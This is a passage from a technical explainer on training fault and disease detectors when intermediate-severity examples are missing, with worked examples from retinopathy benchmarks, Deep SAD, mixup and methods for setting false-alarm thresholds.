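Research on Alzheimer's disease seems to offer a direct test of training on only normal and severe cases. Researchers often train classifiers on brain scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's dementia, then apply them to people with mild cognitive impairment, who have a measurable decline in memory or thinking but can still live independently.

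However, researchers commonly use these classifiers to predict who will develop dementia within a few years, which is different from detecting who has the disease now. Mild cognitive impairment is a set of symptoms that can be caused by early Alzheimer's disease, depression, side effects from medication or damage from small strokes. People with early Alzheimer's disease also decline at different speeds, so a person may have the disease at the time of the scan and not develop dementia before the study ends.

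Suppose that 120 of 200 people with mild cognitive impairment have early Alzheimer's disease, and that the 60 of them with the most advanced disease develop dementia within three years. The table compares two hypothetical detectors.

| People flagged | As a detector of present disease | As a predictor of dementia within three years |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 with the disease | Catches 100%, no false alarms | Catches 100%, 43% false alarms |
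| Only the 60 most advanced | Catches 50%, no false alarms | Catches 100%, no false alarms |

The detector that misses the 60 mildest cases gets a perfect score for predicting dementia, while the one that finds every case appears to make 60 mistakes among the 140 people who do not develop dementia during the study. Scoring detectors on later dementia could therefore favor the one that misses mild cases, which is the failure an engineer wants to find.

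A low score is also hard to interpret because the classifier may have missed early disease or found disease that progressed slowly. To measure detection, researchers need evidence of the disease from around the time of the scan, such as a spinal-fluid test or a scan for the proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease. They also need to report the detection rate separately for mild cases.

### From moderate to severe retinopathy

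In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), Band, Rudner and colleagues tested whether classifiers could recognise disease more severe than any in their training data. This severity-shift task, part of their RETINA benchmark, uses EyePACS, a large collection of retina photographs that medical experts graded on the five-level retinopathy scale.

The classifiers had to separate moderate or worse disease, which calls for referral to an eye specialist, from mild or no disease. Band and colleagues removed all 1,581 severe and proliferative images from the training set, leaving 33,545. They combined the removed images with 1,943 severe and proliferative images from the original test set to make a separate test set of 3,524. The ordinary test set had 40,727 images with at most moderate disease.

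Band and colleagues compared six methods, each as a single network and as an ensemble of three. They used the same network design throughout and chose the settings without looking at severe images. The table shows five of the twelve results. The "radial" network is one of several that learn a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value.

| Method | AUC, at most moderate disease | AUC with severe images added | Severe images detected |
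|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 82.0% | 86.3% | 74.4% |
| Ensemble of plain networks | 85.1% | 88.9% | 74.5% |
| Dropout network | 89.2% | 92.0% | 86.4% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 90.6% | 93.1% | 87.4% |
| Radial network | 76.9% | 82.2% | 52.0% |

Band and colleagues were surprised by how well the classifiers generalised, because the AUC rose when they added the severe images. But even the best method missed about one severe case in eight, and the worst missed nearly half. The radial network's result also varied between training runs, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

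The AUC and the detection rate differ because the AUC measures only how images are ranked and does not depend on the threshold. The benchmark's published counts and AUC figures imply that, for separating severe images from those with mild or no disease, the AUC is about 94% for the plain network and 92% for the radial network. The radial network thus ranked most severe cases above most harmless ones, yet it labelled almost half of the severe cases harmless. Much of its failure seems to come from a misplaced threshold.

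Overall accuracy would have hidden these misses. The plain network classified 87.9% of the ordinary test set correctly, but a program that labelled every image harmless would have scored about 85%, because about that share of the images showed mild or no disease.

Band and colleagues measured each prediction's uncertainty, which is highest when the network gives both labels a probability of 50%. The plain network and two of the other methods made many low-uncertainty errors on severe images. If a clinic sent only uncertain cases to a doctor, nobody would check these images.

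Setting aside the most uncertain half of the severe images raised the detection rate on the rest to 93.2% for the plain network and 99.5% for the dropout network, but only to 59.3% for the radial network. These figures are optimistic for a clinic, which doesn't know in advance which images are severe. It has to set aside the most uncertain images from all its patients, and many of those images may show mild or moderate disease.

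Uncertainty was also a poor sign that an image was more severe than the training examples. The dropout network was more uncertain about a severe image than about an ordinary test image only 35% of the time. This is reasonable, since an image with many clear signs of disease should get a confident "diseased" label. The two methods that detected the largest share of severe cases were the worst at marking them as unfamiliar. The radial ensemble was the best at marking them, with an AUC of 80%, but it detected only 54% of them. Jin and colleagues also measured uncertainty on retina images, which a later section covers.

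### Why the middle is harder to fill than the end

Classifiers usually do better on cases more severe than those they were trained on than on cases that fall between their training groups. In the example with one measurement, a classifier trained on healthy cases centred on 0 and moderate cases centred on 5 would have its boundary at 2.5. It would catch nearly all severe cases, centred on 10, because they lie even farther from the healthy group. If it were trained on healthy and severe cases instead, its boundary would be at 5 and it would miss half of the moderate cases.

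The training data in RETINA also restricted more tightly where the boundary could fall, because they included mild cases labeled "harmless" and moderate cases labeled "diseased". A classifier trained only on normal and severe cases has no examples that close to the boundary on either side.

This advantage depends on severe cases also showing the signs of moderate ones. Band and colleagues note that many signs of moderate retinopathy look like weaker versions of those in severe disease. But some signs, such as bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, appear only in severe disease. A classifier trained without examples of such bleeding has not learned to associate it with disease, and the blood may hide the smaller signs that the classifier has learned.

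Nakayama, Matos and colleagues (2024) write in *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle* that training data with too many mild cases may produce models that miss severe retinopathy, and that too many severe cases may produce models that miss mild retinopathy. They present this as a general risk and do not test it. RETINA gives some support to the first claim, since its classifiers did miss severe cases. It does not show how many of those misses the training data caused, because that would require knowing how often the same networks detect severe cases after training on all five grades. The chiller experiments support the second claim for one machine. The two risks are unlikely to be equally large for a disease whose signs simply grow stronger.

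### When experts disagree about mild disease

Some apparent misses are errors in the labels. Graders of retina images can overlook the tiny dots of early retinopathy or mistake them for flaws in the photograph. Nakayama and colleagues note that graders apply criteria differently, and Band and colleagues acknowledge that some EyePACS labels are wrong.

Suppose a detector flags 60% of true mild cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy eyes. If 200 of 1,000 images labeled "mild" actually show healthy eyes, the detector will flag 480 of the true mild cases and 10 of the healthy eyes. Its measured detection rate will be 49%, although the true rate is 60%.

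Label errors in the normal group can do more damage. If 100 of 1,000 "normal" images actually show mild disease, the same detector will raise 105 alarms in this group, for an apparent false-alarm rate of 10.5%, even though more than half of those alarms are correct. Raising the threshold to bring the apparent rate down to 5% would make the detector miss more mild cases. If the training set contains the same errors, they also directly train the classifier to label some mild cases as normal.

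Asking several experts helps, but a majority vote can remove subtle findings. If three graders each have an independent 40% chance of noticing a faint sign, at least one will notice it in 78% of cases, but a majority will in only 35%. Nakayama and colleagues suggest consensus or expert adjudication to make labels more reliable. When graders discuss an image, one who saw the sign can point it out to the others.

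Researchers who want to know how many misses are real should ask experts to recheck the missed cases mixed with a random sample of the detector's other results, including normal images. The experts should not see the original grade or the detector's output. Rechecking only the misses would be less fair, because it would correct labels when the correction helps the detector and leave other errors in place.

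## Choosing the training data

The choice of training data depends mostly on which cases an engineer can get. Some engineers who can't get real intermediate cases make their own by mixing, simulating or generating data.

### Normal data only

One-class support vector machines, autoencoders and memory banks measure an input's departure from the healthy cases in different ways.

A one-class support vector machine draws its boundary using a kernel k(x, xᵢ), a measure of similarity between an input x and a training case xᵢ, which typically falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. The anomaly score is

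s(x) = ρ − Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ. A positive score means that x lies outside the boundary. Nicchiotti, Fromaigeat and Etienne (2016) explain in *Machine Learning Strategy for Fault Classification Using Only Nominal Data* that the engineer also chooses a cap on the share of training cases outside the boundary. When x is far from every healthy case, its similarity to each one is close to zero and the score levels off at ρ. A severe fault and a much worse one can therefore get nearly the same score.

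An autoencoder compresses its input x through a narrow layer, then reconstructs it as x̂. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖. Suppose two measurements on a healthy machine always rise and fall together, and the narrow layer stores only their common value. A fault that raises only the first measurement by 3 gives the reading (3, 0), which the autoencoder reconstructs as (1.5, 1.5), an error of about 2.1. A fault that raises both by 3 gives (3, 3), which it reconstructs perfectly. An autoencoder can therefore miss a fault that looks like an ordinary change in load.

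A nearest-neighbour memory bank stores healthy examples and scores an input by its distance to the closest one. PatchCore, a widely used version for images, stores features of small patches. An image's score depends mainly on the patch that is farthest from its nearest match, so a small flaw can raise the score even if the rest of the image looks normal.

Averaging over the whole image would hide such a flaw. Suppose an autoencoder's error is 0.05 on healthy parts of a scan and 0.5 on a lesion that covers 1% of it. The lesion raises the average error from 0.05 to 0.0545. *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection* (2026), which looks for disease in cross-sectional scans of the retina, averages only the largest 5% of the errors. In the example, the lesion would raise that average from 0.05 to 0.14.

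Normal-only detectors can work well when the engineer knows which measurements to watch. Nicchiotti and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three faults in a test rig with two spinning disks, using only measurements that experts expected the fault to affect. An alarm from any of the three counted as a detection. Support vector machines gave false alarms on 0.4% of healthy readings and missed no faults, while autoencoders gave false alarms on 11.4% and missed 11.0% of faults. These figures are optimistic because the researchers tried several settings for each method and reported the best results.

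They also attached small weights to the disks while recording some of the healthy data, to vary it. This probably reduces false alarms, but it also trains the detector to label a slight imbalance as healthy, when it could be an early fault on a real machine.

### How well normal-only scores follow severity

*Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?* (Cao, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) tests whether anomaly scores rise with severity. Its benchmark, MAD-Bench, has six datasets, and the detectors train only on normal images.

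| Dataset | Normal images | Anomalies, from mildest to most severe |
|---|---|---|
| MultiDogs-MAD | One breed of dog | Other breeds, cats, birds, flowers |
| MVTec-MAD and VisA-MAD | Intact products | Minor, moderate and severe defects |
| DRD-MAD | Healthy retinas | Mild, moderate, severe and proliferative retinopathy |
| Covid19-MAD | Normal chest X-rays | Six levels of lung involvement |
| SkinLesion-MAD | Healthy skin | Benign, precancerous and cancerous lesions |

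The main measure of severity ranking is the C-index:

C = (pairs in which the more severe case has the higher score) ÷ (all pairs that differ in severity)

Suppose two normal cases score 0.1 and 0.3, two mild ones 0.2 and 0.6, and two severe ones 0.5 and 0.9. Of the 12 pairs that differ in severity, two are in the wrong order, because the normal case at 0.3 scores higher than the mild one at 0.2, and the mild case at 0.6 scores higher than the severe one at 0.5. The C-index is therefore 10/12, or 83%. A random ranking would average 50%.

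The best conventional detectors scored above 80% on the dogs, both sets of products and the skin lesions, but only 66% on retinopathy and 67% on COVID-19. Cao and colleagues also gave three normal examples and a description of the severity scale to language models that accept images, then asked for a score from 0 to 100. The best of these models reached 69% on retinopathy and 81% on COVID-19.

The C-index is a poor guide to early detection because it also counts pairs in which both cases are abnormal. The retinopathy test set has 700 images at each of five levels. A detector that ranked every diseased eye above every healthy one, but put the diseased eyes in random order, would have a C-index of only 70%. On the COVID-19 images, a memory-bank method called PNI had a C-index of 63%, compared with 81% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But PNI separated the mildest cases from normal ones better, with an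 AUC of 85% against 77%.

A separate AUC for each severity level is more useful. The next table gives these figures for retinopathy.

| Severity | PatchCore | PNI | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | 48% | 50% | 47% |
| Moderate | 54% | 56% | 60% | 58% |
| Severe | 63% | 67% | 76% | 71% |
| Proliferative | 78% | 80% | 78% | 84% |

All 14 detectors in the benchmark scored between 46% and 53% on mild retinopathy. Changing the threshold would barely help any of them, because their scores hardly distinguish mild disease from none. Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing the Test* that scores can fall to chance or reverse when anomalies overlap with normal cases in a detector's features.

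Minor product defects were much easier to find. PatchCore's AUC for them was 99% on MVTec-MAD, about the same as for severe defects. But these datasets grade severity by economic cost, and a scratch that costs little may still be easy to see. When Cao and colleagues graded the same defects by area instead, PatchCore's C-index rose from 80% to 87%. They concluded that conventional detectors are biased towards large anomalies. If the same is true of retina images, the tiny dots of early retinopathy would be especially hard to detect.

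Cao and colleagues presented MAD-Bench in 2026 at a workshop of CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The language models in the table date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

### Adding severe cases

A detector learns from labelled severe cases which departures from normal matter. In the chiller tests, classifiers trained with these cases did as well as normal-only detectors at SL1 and much better from SL2 upwards. The retina results also suggest that labels help. The RETINA classifiers separated moderate disease from mild or none with an AUC of up to 91%, while the normal-only detectors in MAD-Bench barely separated moderate disease from healthy eyes. However, the RETINA training set included mild and moderate cases, so these results don't show how well a classifier would do if only severe cases were labelled as disease.

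Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) found in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* that labelled anomalies can also make a detector worse. They mainly compared Deep SVDD, which trains only on normal data, with Deep SAD, which adds labelled anomalies.

Deep SVDD trains a network to place normal cases close to a fixed centre. The anomaly score of an input is its distance D from that centre. Deep SAD keeps this rule and pushes labelled anomalies away from the centre:

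- loss for a normal case = D²
- loss for a labelled anomaly = 1/D²

A labelled anomaly at distance 0.5 from the centre has a loss of 4. At distance 3, the loss is 0.11, and doubling the distance to 6 reduces it by only 0.08. Once an obvious symptom has moved the severe cases far from the centre, learning their subtler signs would barely reduce the loss. An anomaly that resembles normal cases starts close to the centre, so it has a large loss and changes the network much more.

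Ye and colleagues trained models on one normal class and one class of labelled anomalies, then tested them on other classes. They used two datasets, one of small pictures of clothing and one of satellite measurements of land. The table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Normal class | Labelled anomalies | Anomalies in the test | Deep SVDD | Deep SAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tops | Sneakers | Shirts | 9% | 11% |
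| Tops | Sneakers | Sandals | 30% | 99% |
| Tops | Shirts | Pullovers | 13% | 90% |
| Tops | Shirts | Boots | 92% | 29% |
| Very damp grey soil | Red soil | Damp grey soil | 12% | 25% |
| Very damp grey soil | Red soil | Grey soil | 43% | 68% |
| Very damp grey soil | Damp grey soil | Grey soil | 45% | 92% |
| Very damp grey soil | Damp grey soil | Cotton crop | 96% | 80% |

Training on labelled anomalies that looked very different from the normal class, such as sneakers, rarely made the detector worse at finding other anomalies, but it did little to improve detection of near-normal classes such as shirts. Training on anomalies that resembled the normal class greatly improved detection of similar anomalies but often made the detector worse at finding dissimilar ones.

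Types of clothing have no order of severity. The three grey soils come closer to having one because they seem to differ mainly in moisture. If very damp soil is "normal", damp soil is a mild departure and ordinary grey soil a larger one. Training on labelled damp soil raised detection of ordinary grey soil from 45% to 92%. Ye and colleagues did not test whether training on ordinary grey soil improves detection of damp soil. They did train on red soil, an obvious but unrelated departure, which raised detection of damp soil only from 12% to 25%.

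The chiller results and those of Ye and colleagues are compatible if the usefulness of severe labels depends on whether mild and severe cases share features. In the earlier example with 100 features, a distance check catches 4.8% of mild faults that shift the readings by three standard deviations. The best linear rule for separating healthy and severe cases catches more if the angle between the mild and severe shifts is less than about 77°. With ten features, the distance check catches 26%, so the linear rule does better only if the angle is less than about 56°. Severe labels are therefore most useful when there are many measurements and mild faults affect some of the same ones as severe faults.

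If the angle is close to 90°, Deep SAD has some protection that a two-class classifier lacks, because it still pulls normal cases towards the centre. With sneakers as its labelled anomalies, it caught 13% of pullovers, the same as without labels. But this protection can fail. The Hypersphere Classifier, a similar method, caught 11% of trousers after training with sneakers, compared with 32% for Deep SVDD.

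Methods trained only on normal cases also remain competitive when the labels don't cover every disease. *BenchReAD* (2025) tested detectors on retinal diseases that were in the training data and on others that weren't, and PatchCore, a normal-only method, ranked second overall.

An engineer can check whether severe labels help by training one detector with them and one without, then comparing their detection rates at the same false-alarm rate. Ye and colleagues call the difference the relative scoring bias. They show that the error in estimating it shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving the error takes about four times as many cases. The test set needs some real intermediate cases, because testing only on severe ones would measure whether the labels help with faults the detector has already seen.

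### A few real intermediate cases

Even a few real intermediate cases can show which measurements change first. Suppose a mild fault shifts one measurement by three standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged, but the engineer doesn't know which measurement shifts. The engineer averages the readings from n mild cases and weights each measurement by how far its average is from the healthy value. More cases reduce the noise in these weights. The table shows roughly how many new mild faults the resulting rule catches at a 1% false-alarm rate, assuming the healthy distribution is well known.

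| Mild cases for training | Caught with 16 measurements | Caught with 100 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 26% |
| 10 | 67% | 40% |
| 20 | 71% | 53% |
| 100 | 74% | 70% |

An engineer who knew the right measurement would catch 75%. With 16 measurements, as on the chiller, ten cases provide most of the possible benefit. With 100, a single case is barely better than the distance check. A pretrained network may need fewer cases, as in the tests by Fort and colleagues. A later section describes experiments in which Jin and colleagues varied the share of intermediate cases in the training data.

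The calculation assumes the cases are independent. A thousand readings from one leaking chiller during one afternoon share the same weather, load and sensor errors, so they may be little more informative than a single case. Ten cases from ten machines are usually more useful.

The soil results suggest labelling the mildest cases that an expert can confirm, because labels for a small departure helped to detect a larger one. The engineer should also keep the severe cases. When Ye and colleagues used only shirts as labelled anomalies, Deep SAD caught 12% of sneakers and 29% of boots. When half the labelled anomalies were sneakers, it caught 100% and 95%, and its detection rate for shirts fell only from 71% to 69%. Even with 90% shirts and 10% sneakers, it caught 100% of sneakers. But with the half-and-half mixture it caught only 5% of trousers, compared with 32% for Deep SVDD, so the mixture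 did not help to detect anomalies unlike either labelled group.

The engineer can look for mild cases in an unlabelled archive by first checking the cases that score highest on an existing detector. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 healthy cases and 100 mild ones, and the engineer uses the single-measurement detector described earlier. An expert who checked every case above the 99th percentile of healthy scores would examine about 175 cases and find 75 mild ones. A random sample of the same size would contain about two mild cases.

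This works badly if the detector relies on the wrong features. In the example with two measurements, the same procedure would find about 107 cases. Only seven of them would be mild faults, and those would be unusual ones that happened to score high. It is safer to spend part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen cases, or on cases that a different type of detector ranks highly.

*Gradient based Severity Labeling for Biomarker Classification in OCT* (2026) uses anomaly scores instead of expert grades to give unlabelled retina scans approximate severity labels. It defines severity as how anomalous a scan looks compared with healthy ones. Scoring scans this way is much cheaper than paying experts to grade them, but the labels are only useful for separating mild disease from none if the scores can distinguish the two, which they can't in MAD-Bench.

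### Mixing normal and severe examples

An engineer with no intermediate cases can try to fill the gap with mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples and their labels:

- new input = (1 − λ) × normal input + λ × severe input
- new label = (1 − λ) × 0 + λ × 1 = λ

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.3, a healthy reading of (0, 0) and a severe one of (3, 10) give a new reading of (0.9, 3) with the label 0.3. In its general form, mixup also blends pairs from the same class.

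Mixing can correct a detector's extreme confidence. In the example with one measurement, a reading of 3 lies 30% of the way from healthy to severe, but the original classifier gave it a severe-class probability of about 2 in a billion. A classifier that fitted the blended labels well would give the same reading a probability of about 0.3. This is below the default threshold of 0.5, so the classifier would still label the case normal.

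The engineer could instead label every blend "faulty". If λ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are as many blends as healthy cases, the boundary moves from 5 to about 1.7. The classifier then catches about 91% of mild faults with readings centred on 3, and raises false alarms on about 5% of healthy machines. But lowering the original classifier's threshold to a reading of 1.7 would have the same effect, because adding the blends doesn't change how the classifier ranks readings.

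Blends are more useful for flexible classifiers whose scores may dip between the two training classes, because the blended labels rise steadily from 0 to 1 and so discourage dips.

Mixing produces realistic mild faults only if faults develop in a straight line from normal to severe. In the example with two measurements, real mild faults centre on (3, 0), because the second measurement doesn't change until later. Every blend of (0, 0) and (3, 10) lies on the line between them, which comes no closer to (3, 0) than about 2.9 standard deviations. The best linear rule for separating healthy cases from blends is still 3x₁ + 10x₂, so it detects no more mild faults than before.

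Blending can make the problem worse because averaging two readings reduces their random noise, to 0.76 of its usual size when λ = 0.3. A flexible classifier can then learn that faulty cases stay unusually close to the line, and assign a higher probability of being normal to a reading of (3, 0).

Real faults often develop in stages. In the bearing recordings of Ince and colleagues, early faults appeared in the natural-resonance zone before the bearing-defect zone. A blend of a healthy and a severe recording would contain faint signs of the fault in both zones, which a real early fault doesn't show. Blending two retina photographs would superimpose one patient's blood vessels on another's, which doesn't look like an otherwise healthy retina with a few tiny dots.

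### Simulated and generated faults

A simulation can reproduce the stages that mixing leaves out. A model of a chiller with its controller could show the inlet vanes responding to a fault before the water temperature changes. An engineer can run the model at any fault severity. For images, an engineer can add artificial lesions of varying size and contrast to healthy scans.

The quality of simulated training data depends on how accurately the simulator models early faults. If the simulator leaves out the first symptom, the training data will too. A classifier may also learn to recognise simulated data instead of the fault. For example, if all the normal readings come from a real machine and all the faulty ones from a simulator with less sensor noise, the classifier can separate them by noise alone. Simulating healthy operation as well removes this shortcut.

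The severity of artificial faults also matters when engineers use them to choose a threshold. *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection* uses normal scans and artificially altered ones to find the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this threshold lies halfway between the two peaks. Artificial faults that are too obvious therefore make the threshold too high to detect mild disease, just as real severe cases do.

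A generative model can produce near-normal anomalies without a theory of how the fault arises. In *Fake It Until You Make It*, Mirzaei, Salehi and colleagues train an image generator on normal images and use its imperfect output as examples of anomalies. They then fine-tune a classifier to distinguish the generated images from the normal ones, aiming for a tight boundary around the normal images.

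A tight boundary helps only if it excludes the changes that real faults cause. With 100 features, a random direction typically lies about 85° from the direction of any particular fault, so most random departures from normal provide almost no information about that fault. The classifier may also learn flaws found only in generated images, such as blurred edges. If some generated images are indistinguishable from normal ones, labelling them "anomalous" makes false alarms more likely.

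Artificial faults are easiest to trust when the engineer can compare them with a few real ones. If a classifier can easily distinguish real mild faults from artificial ones of the same severity, the artificial ones probably lack some feature of the real ones.

### Ordered classes and regression

An ordinary classifier treats severity levels as unrelated labels. An ordered-class model uses the fact that SL1 lies between SL0 and SL2. It calculates one severity score s(x) and places four cutoffs, b₁ to b₄, along it:

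P(severity above level k − 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s(x) − bₖ))), with b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ b₃ ≤ b₄

The probability of a level is the probability of that level or worse minus the probability of the next level or worse. With cutoffs at 1, 3, 5 and 7 and a score of 2, the probability of any fault is 73% and that of SL2 or worse is 27%, so the probability of SL1 is 46%.

Ordered-class models suit retinopathy grading. In *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, El Bellaj, Benradi and colleagues (2026) used images from three graded collections to train an ordered-class model that also estimates its uncertainty.

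With only SL0 and SL4 in the training set, the order of the classes adds no information. Raising b₁ increases the probability that the model assigns to SL0 for normal examples, and lowering b₄ increases the probability that it assigns to SL4 for severe ones. Training therefore pushes these cutoffs towards each other until all four coincide. The three middle levels then get a probability of zero, and the model becomes an ordinary two-class classifier.

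Regression predicts severity as a number, so an engineer could assign 0 to healthy machines and 4 to severe faults and hope that mild faults come out near 1. In the two-measurement example, a linear regression trained this way predicts an average severity of 0.07 for healthy machines and 0.39 for mild faults at (3, 0), both of which round to 0. The regression gives the two measurements the same relative weights as the linear classifier, so it ranks the cases in the same order.

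Adding labeled intermediate cases to the training data fixes both the ordered-class model and the regression model. From these labels, an ordered-class model can learn where to put its cutoffs, and either model can learn to use measurements that change early. An ordered-class model doesn't require evenly spaced grades, so it is a better choice than regression when the step from SL1 to SL2 may be larger than the step from SL2 to SL3.

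A large pretrained model may already contain some information about the severity scale. *Probe-VAD* (2026), a method for finding anomalies in video without further training, represents severity as a series of ordered propositions. Using more severity thresholds consistently improved its rankings, although a moderate number gave most of the benefit. The language models in MAD-Bench also received a description of the severity scale instead of labelled examples. They still ranked mild retinopathy no better than chance, so a description of the scale can't replace the ability to detect the early signs.

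### Comparing the choices

| Training data or method | What it requires | Main benefit | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cases only | Healthy cases from all ordinary conditions | Needs no faults and may catch new ones | Mild faults are lost in normal variation |
| Normal and severe cases | Confirmed severe cases | Finds milder faults that share their signs | Misses early faults with different signs |
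| Deep SAD | Normal cases and some labelled anomalies | Uses labels but keeps a general check for departures from normal | Near-normal labels can reduce detection of other faults |
| A few real intermediate cases | Expert-confirmed cases from several machines or patients | Shows which measurements change first | Cases are too few or too similar |
| Blends of normal and severe cases | Faults that develop in roughly a straight line | Makes scores rise steadily between the classes | Blends show symptoms that real early faults lack |
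| Simulated faults | An accurate model of how the fault develops | Provides any severity in any quantity | The classifier learns to recognise the simulator |
| Generated near-normal anomalies | Many normal cases and a good generator | Tightens the boundary around normal | The classifier learns the generator's flaws |
| Ordered classes or regression | Labels at several severity levels | Uses the order of the levels and reports severity | With only the extremes, it ranks cases like a two-class classifier |

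## Setting the alarm threshold

The false-alarm rate depends only on normal cases, so an engineer can set the threshold without any examples of mild faults. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside some normal cases before training. Keep all the readings from one day, machine or patient on the same side of the split, because a reading from a minute after a training example is almost a copy of it.
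2. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate.
3. Train the detector on the remaining data, score the held-out normal cases and sort the scores. With 1,000 held-out cases and a tolerable rate of 1%, put the threshold at the tenth-highest score.
4. Count the false alarms on normal data from other days, machines or sites.
5. Reset the threshold when normal conditions change, for instance after someone replaces a sensor.

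The third step works because a new normal case is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of scoring above the tenth-highest held-out case is therefore 10 in 1,001. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, write the same rule as a p-value:

p = (1 + number of held-out normal cases that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of held-out normal cases)

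The detector raises an alarm when p is no larger than the tolerable rate. This works for any detector and any distribution of scores, as long as new normal cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

### The original method in radar

This procedure resembles constant false-alarm-rate detection, the radar method mentioned earlier. A radar receiver picks up echoes from targets, along with noise and unwanted echoes from waves or rain. With a fixed threshold, a rough sea would cause many false alarms.

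A simple constant false-alarm-rate detector measures the average power at nearby distances and raises an alarm if the echo's power exceeds a fixed multiple of that average. It leaves out the distances right next to the echo because a target's own signal may spill into them. If the noise power follows an exponential distribution and the average is accurate, a multiple of 13.8 gives one false alarm per million measurements. When the noise doubles, the threshold also doubles, so the false-alarm rate stays the same.

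Jin and colleagues calculate their threshold once from a set of normal cases, rather than updating it continuously as radar systems do, so their false-alarm rate stays constant only while normal operation stays the same.

### How many normal cases are enough

The 141 normal wines in the tests by Jin and colleagues are too few to set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. If the threshold is the highest of the 141 scores, the actual false-alarm rate has a 24% chance of exceeding 1%. If it is the second-highest, the chance is 59%.

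A test on 141 new normal cases is equally imprecise. If one of them raises an alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate runs from 0.02% to 3.9%. For a machine with one reading a minute, that range is from one false alarm every four days to 56 a day.

If none of 300 new normal cases raises an alarm, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 1%. This follows from the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at 3/n after n cases without an event. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that no patient in a drug trial experienced.

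A threshold that exactly meets the tolerable false alarm rate on held-out cases leaves no margin for sampling error. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets with about 500 normal cases each and set the threshold so that at most 5% of those cases exceeded it. The true rate was below 5% in only about half of the datasets, and cross-validation didn't help.

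They proposed a stricter threshold that keeps the true rate within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For n held-out normal cases and a limit α, the engineer finds the largest number m for which

P(at most m of n normal cases exceed the limit's true threshold) = Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ 5%, summed from j = 0 to m

and lets m of the held-out scores lie above the threshold. The next table uses a limit of 1%. Its last column comes from the earlier example with one measurement, in which healthy readings follow N(0,1) and mild faults N(3,1).

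| Held-out normal cases | Scores allowed above the threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Mild faults caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 73% |
| Unlimited | 1% of them | 1% | 75% |

With fewer than 299 cases, even setting the threshold at the highest score can't provide this guarantee. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, avoid this minimum by assuming that the measurements follow bell curves and calculating the threshold from estimated averages and spreads. The assumption matters most at low false-alarm rates. If the scores follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gives 1.9%, and one meant to give 0.1% gives 0.6%.

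All these numbers refer to independent cases. The 5,000 or so readings from one run of the RP-1043 chiller count for far fewer.

### Choosing the rate from the costs

At a false alarm rate of 1%, a machine that is read once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, would have about 14 false alarms a day. Limiting it to one false alarm a month would require a rate of 1 in 43,200, and by the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 130,000 independent normal readings. At 1%, a clinic that examines each patient once a year would have only ten false alarms a year per 1,000 healthy patients.

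If the engineer can put a price on both errors, the best rate follows from the costs. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 machines have a mild fault, and the detector scores each machine once. An inspection costs $200 and always finds the fault, while a missed fault costs $10,000. With the same healthy and mild distributions as before, the costs are:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Mild faults caught | Cost of inspections | Cost of missed faults | Total |
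|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 46 | $11,000 | $536,000 | $547,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 75 | $35,000 | $250,000 | $285,000 |
| 4% | 396 | 89 | $97,000 | $106,000 | $203,000 |
| 10% | 990 | 96 | $217,000 | $43,000 | $260,000 |

The total cost is lowest at a rate of about 4%. In general, an inspection is worthwhile when the probability of a fault, given the score, exceeds the ratio of the cost of an inspection to the cost of a miss, which is 2% here. If a missed fault cost only $2,000, the best rate would be about 1%.

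The calculation depends on how well the detector finds mild faults. An engineer without intermediate cases has to guess this, so the calculation is worth repeating with a pessimistic guess. If mild faults didn't affect the score, only 1% of inspections after an alarm would find one. Each inspection would save $100 on average and cost $200, so the cheapest policy would be to ignore the detector.

Tong and colleagues prefer to set a fixed limit on one type of error when people can't agree on how serious each type is, or when weighing one against the other would be morally unacceptable, as in some medical decisions. For cancer, they would limit missed cases rather than false alarms. This is dangerous if the only diseased examples are severe. In the example, a threshold of 8.36 catches 95% of severe faults, which centre on 10, but almost no mild ones.

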